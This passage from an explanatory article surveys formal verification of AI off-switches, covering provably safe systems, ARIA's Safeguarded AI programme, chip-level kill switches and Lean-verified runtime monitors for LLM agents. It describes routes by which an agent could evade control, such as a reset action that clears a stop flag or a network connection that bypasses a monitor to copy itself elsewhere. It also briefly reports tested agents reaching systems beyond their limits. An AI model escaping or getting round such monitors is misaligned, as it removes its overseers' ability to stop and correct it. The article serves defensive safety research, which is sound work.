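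If the car can stop at one check, a threshold like this for each speed ensures that it can still stop at the next, so by induction it can stop throughout the journey. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and that the sensor measures the distance correctly, but it assumes nothing about the network. For an agent that handles payments, the backup might be a program that completes or cancels transactions in progress, and "safe" would need a more complicated definition than a stopping distance.

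### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to most powerful technology. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets the recipient's specification. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so they don't need to trust the supplier.

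They add provably compliant hardware, which would act only if the action satisfied a formal rule called a provable contract. A graphics processor, for example, would run only programs with a valid proof. Meta-contracts would govern changes to the contracts. For an off-switch, a meta-contract could require all new firmware to come with a proof that the switch still works.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and rewrites them as code with proofs, and a global standard requires powerful hardware to run only that code. People keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks. An AI could produce such programs by writing down what it knows as code, but they acknowledge that this might require human-level AI, which could be too late.

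Training is a problem for this plan because it involves running a network before anyone has proved anything about it. Hardware that ran only programs with a complete safety proof could not be used to train a network. A weaker rule could require a proof only about the program around the network, for example that it stops on a signal and never writes outside its own memory. That would secure the halting mechanism without replacing the network.

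Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI, partly because they think every safe system can be proved safe. That is true only under narrower conditions than their argument needs. Tegmark has also proposed that governments ban artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs without data on side effects.

### Guaranteed safe AI

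*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and anyone can audit this certificate. Goldhaber and Omohundro treat provably safe AI as one strategy within this family.

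A guarantee "relative to the world model" depends on that model's assumptions. If the model of the power cut-off leaves out a backup generator, the certificate can be valid while the servers keep running. The broader approach also allows probabilistic guarantees, so a world model could assign the contactor a failure rate instead of assuming that it always opens.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

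The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Ammann, the programme's director, says the original aim was to show that advanced AI can be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified gatekeeper.

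ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 teams working on theory. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, the same baseline that non-interference uses.

Another nine teams worked on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One aimed to produce guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The other studied AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where the lack of safety guarantees has kept companies from adopting this kind of AI.

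The plan changed because AI improved faster than the programme's designers had expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop machine-learning systems that could use the programme's tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon acquire many of these abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme in late 2025 and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

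In 2026, ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said this was because rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that risky dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

Results so far are mostly groundwork. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. On 3 December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page carried a call for teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the previous call, and the page listed no deployed system with a quantitative safety guarantee.

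The new direction is less ambitious about AI behaviour, but it suits an off-switch better. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for internet connections. Unlike a power cut-off, a firewall around the servers could support the assumption that no copy of the AI system runs elsewhere.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has an exact symbolic description of the physical world. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars have no proof that they won't crash. Omohundro replied that known physics accurately predicts everything that happens at ordinary energies, and that every branch of engineering has formal models and design rules. Critics answered that nobody can derive from fundamental physics how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements instead, and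 add large safety margins where their models are weak.

Measurements and safety margins are enough for contactors. Engineers can open thousands of them under load and choose a model rated for several times the expected current. This can give a very good estimate of reliability, though not a proof. Nobody can test an operator's judgement, or an agent's influence on it, in the same way.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data that detailed models need. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But a proof doesn't always have to simulate a system in detail. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy never changes if there is no friction:

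E = ½mv² + ½kx², so |x| ≤ √(2E/k) at all times

If E is 1 joule and k is 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from the centre. This bound requires one measurement of energy and holds for any length of time. Omohundro was asked whether a brain or a large network has any such simple quantity. He agreed that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, and proposed proving that they operate within constraints. A cut-off is one such constraint.

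Dickson also objects that the buyer of a verified machine can check the proof but not whether the machine matches it. Omohundro answers that a proof removes the need to trust the designer. However, the proof can show only that the design is right, not that the factory followed it. Ammann lists how to show outsiders that a proof applies to a particular system among the programme's open challenges.

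Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but expected it to help little with modelling until it far surpassed human experts. In 2024, Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and the research results that AI systems proved in 2026 largely support them. Those results do not provide a model of an operator's mind, so Dickson's point about modelling still applies to the assumptions that matter most for a switch.

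### Is verification worth the effort?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal methods but thinks their advocates overclaim. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Proving only the switch avoids this problem. He also objects that a proof based on a world model still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather list the threats directly.

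An assume-guarantee proof is partly a list of assumptions. Unlike an informal list, it can't be completed until someone writes down every assumption the argument needs. In the power cut-off example, the servers' guarantee can't be proved without the clause about other power sources. But the proof can't reveal a cable that is missing from the formal model, so people still have to inspect the building.

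Hatfield-Dodds is most sceptical about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In reply, Omohundro proposes starting with digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for high-security laboratories. A cut-off on a DNA synthesiser would avoid the issue, because stopping the machine doesn't require predicting what its products do, although someone would still have to know when to stop it.

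He also expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and thinks a ban on agents would be unstable because anyone can turn an advisory tool into an agent by putting it in a loop. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that networks are uniquely good at learning tasks, not at carrying them out, so code extracted from a network need not perform worse. So far, people have extracted such code only from very small networks. A switch addresses the first objection better because the network stays in use, and the drawbacks are extra equipment and occasional interruptions. It doesn't address the second, because someone else can run the same network without a switch.

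### Assumptions that have failed

There is good evidence that verified components can withstand attack. Ammann recounts that in HACMS, a US military research programme, components including the seL4 kernel held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. When verified systems fail, the cause tends to lie outside the proof. For example, one fault in the verified compression library lean-zip was in supporting code that the proofs had assumed to be correct.

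Hardware assumptions can fail too. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX, a processor feature that isolates sensitive programs, as an existing example of secure hardware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that researchers have found many vulnerabilities in it. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. Each time the chip runs a rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, and once full it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover the capacitor.

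People can also undermine a sound mechanism. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

The assumption that no copy runs elsewhere has little support. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached systems outside their intended limits. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that disclosures of unintended behaviour by agents have increased scrutiny of AI safety.

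Proving this assumption is much harder than proving the firmware. Engineers can't show that an agent is unable to break into any other computer just by modeling one program and its inputs, as they would to show that the program resists outside interference. They would need a model of every computer the agent can reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered. Cutting the agent's connections makes the problem smaller but makes the agent less useful. Omohundro has acknowledged that AI hiding outside verified infrastructure could be a huge problem, and that the risk is highest before such infrastructure is universal.

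### Switches in data centres and chips

The simplest hardware shutdown is to unplug the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders could check this by measuring the site's power draw, accounting for its generators, and perhaps looking for heat with thermal cameras. Unplugging a whole site also stops any hospital records or payment systems it hosts, so the paper recommends housing essential services in a separate building from the AI chips. An operator could instead unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors could confirm this with cameras or visits.

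A switch inside the chip would be more selective. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through each AI chip, varied and duplicated enough that an attacker could not easily bypass them all. The chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, random numbers used only once, which could worry operators of data centres that allow no outside connections. A faulty block could also stop a chip that has permission to run. The paper offers a design, not a proof, and acknowledges that outsiders could trust it only after investigating the design, manufacturing and handling of keys.

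New chips take years to design, and replacing old ones takes even longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, so millions of chips might have to be replaced. The paper therefore also considers separate verification hardware, which designers can make simple and secure without delaying the AI chip. The external controller in the power cut-off has the same advantage.

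Verification of real AI chips is at an early stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) presents a case study of NVDLA, an AI accelerator with a public design. The study covers only the module through which configuration requests enter the chip, which is a sensible place to look for unauthorised commands.

### Verified monitors for AI agents

A software monitor can block individual actions by checking each one before the agent takes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes run-time monitoring as the most mature of the verification methods it reviews. In tests, a monitor called AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe operations by coding agents. Some newer systems try to prove that their rules have no gaps.

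*Tether* (2026) uses Lean to show that a monitor's policy, here meaning its set of rules, keeps a property over action sequences of any length. The theorem has this form:

for every sequence a, exec(S0, a) is not a bad state

where exec(S0, a) is the state that the monitor reaches from its starting state S0 after the actions in a. Suppose the rules set a flag when the operator orders a stop and refuse all work while the flag is on. A proof by induction shows that no single action can lead from a good state to one in which the monitor approves work after a stop. If the agent can also use a "reset" action that clears the flag, the sequence stop, reset, work is a counterexample. A language model writes the proof or proposes the counterexample, and Lean checks it. The theorem is about abstract actions, so it also depends on the monitor translating each real command into the right one.

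Other projects have proved different parts of the problem.

| Work | What it establishes | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) | A monitor for several cooperating agents evaluates its rules correctly; checked in Lean | Whether the rules describe what people want |
| *PerMIT* (2026) | Integrity properties of an agent's stored memory, for one user; checked in Lean | The version shared between users, and its probability bounds |
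| *Lean4Agent* (2026) | Properties of a planned workflow, modelled in Lean | Run-time checks that rely partly on a language model's judgement |
| *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) | A kill switch refused every change that a hostile agent tried to make to itself in tests | Attacks of kinds the tests didn't include |

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* comes closest to an off-switch but has the least proof. When the operator set the agent's permitted autonomy to zero, the kernel refused even harmless changes. The paper describes this as evidence of robustness, not a completeness proof. The experiment measured only whether the kernel gave permission, so it doesn't show that the agent's process stopped.

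*PerMIT* shows that even a careful proof can leave much about a design unproven. Its documentation lists ten differences between the Lean model and the design, along with errors in the specification found during formalisation. Writing the proof therefore improved the specification, and readers can use the list to decide where to look for further faults.

Each of these monitors can block only the actions that pass through it. If an agent can open a network connection without going through the monitor, it can start a copy of itself on another machine without breaking any rule the monitor enforces.
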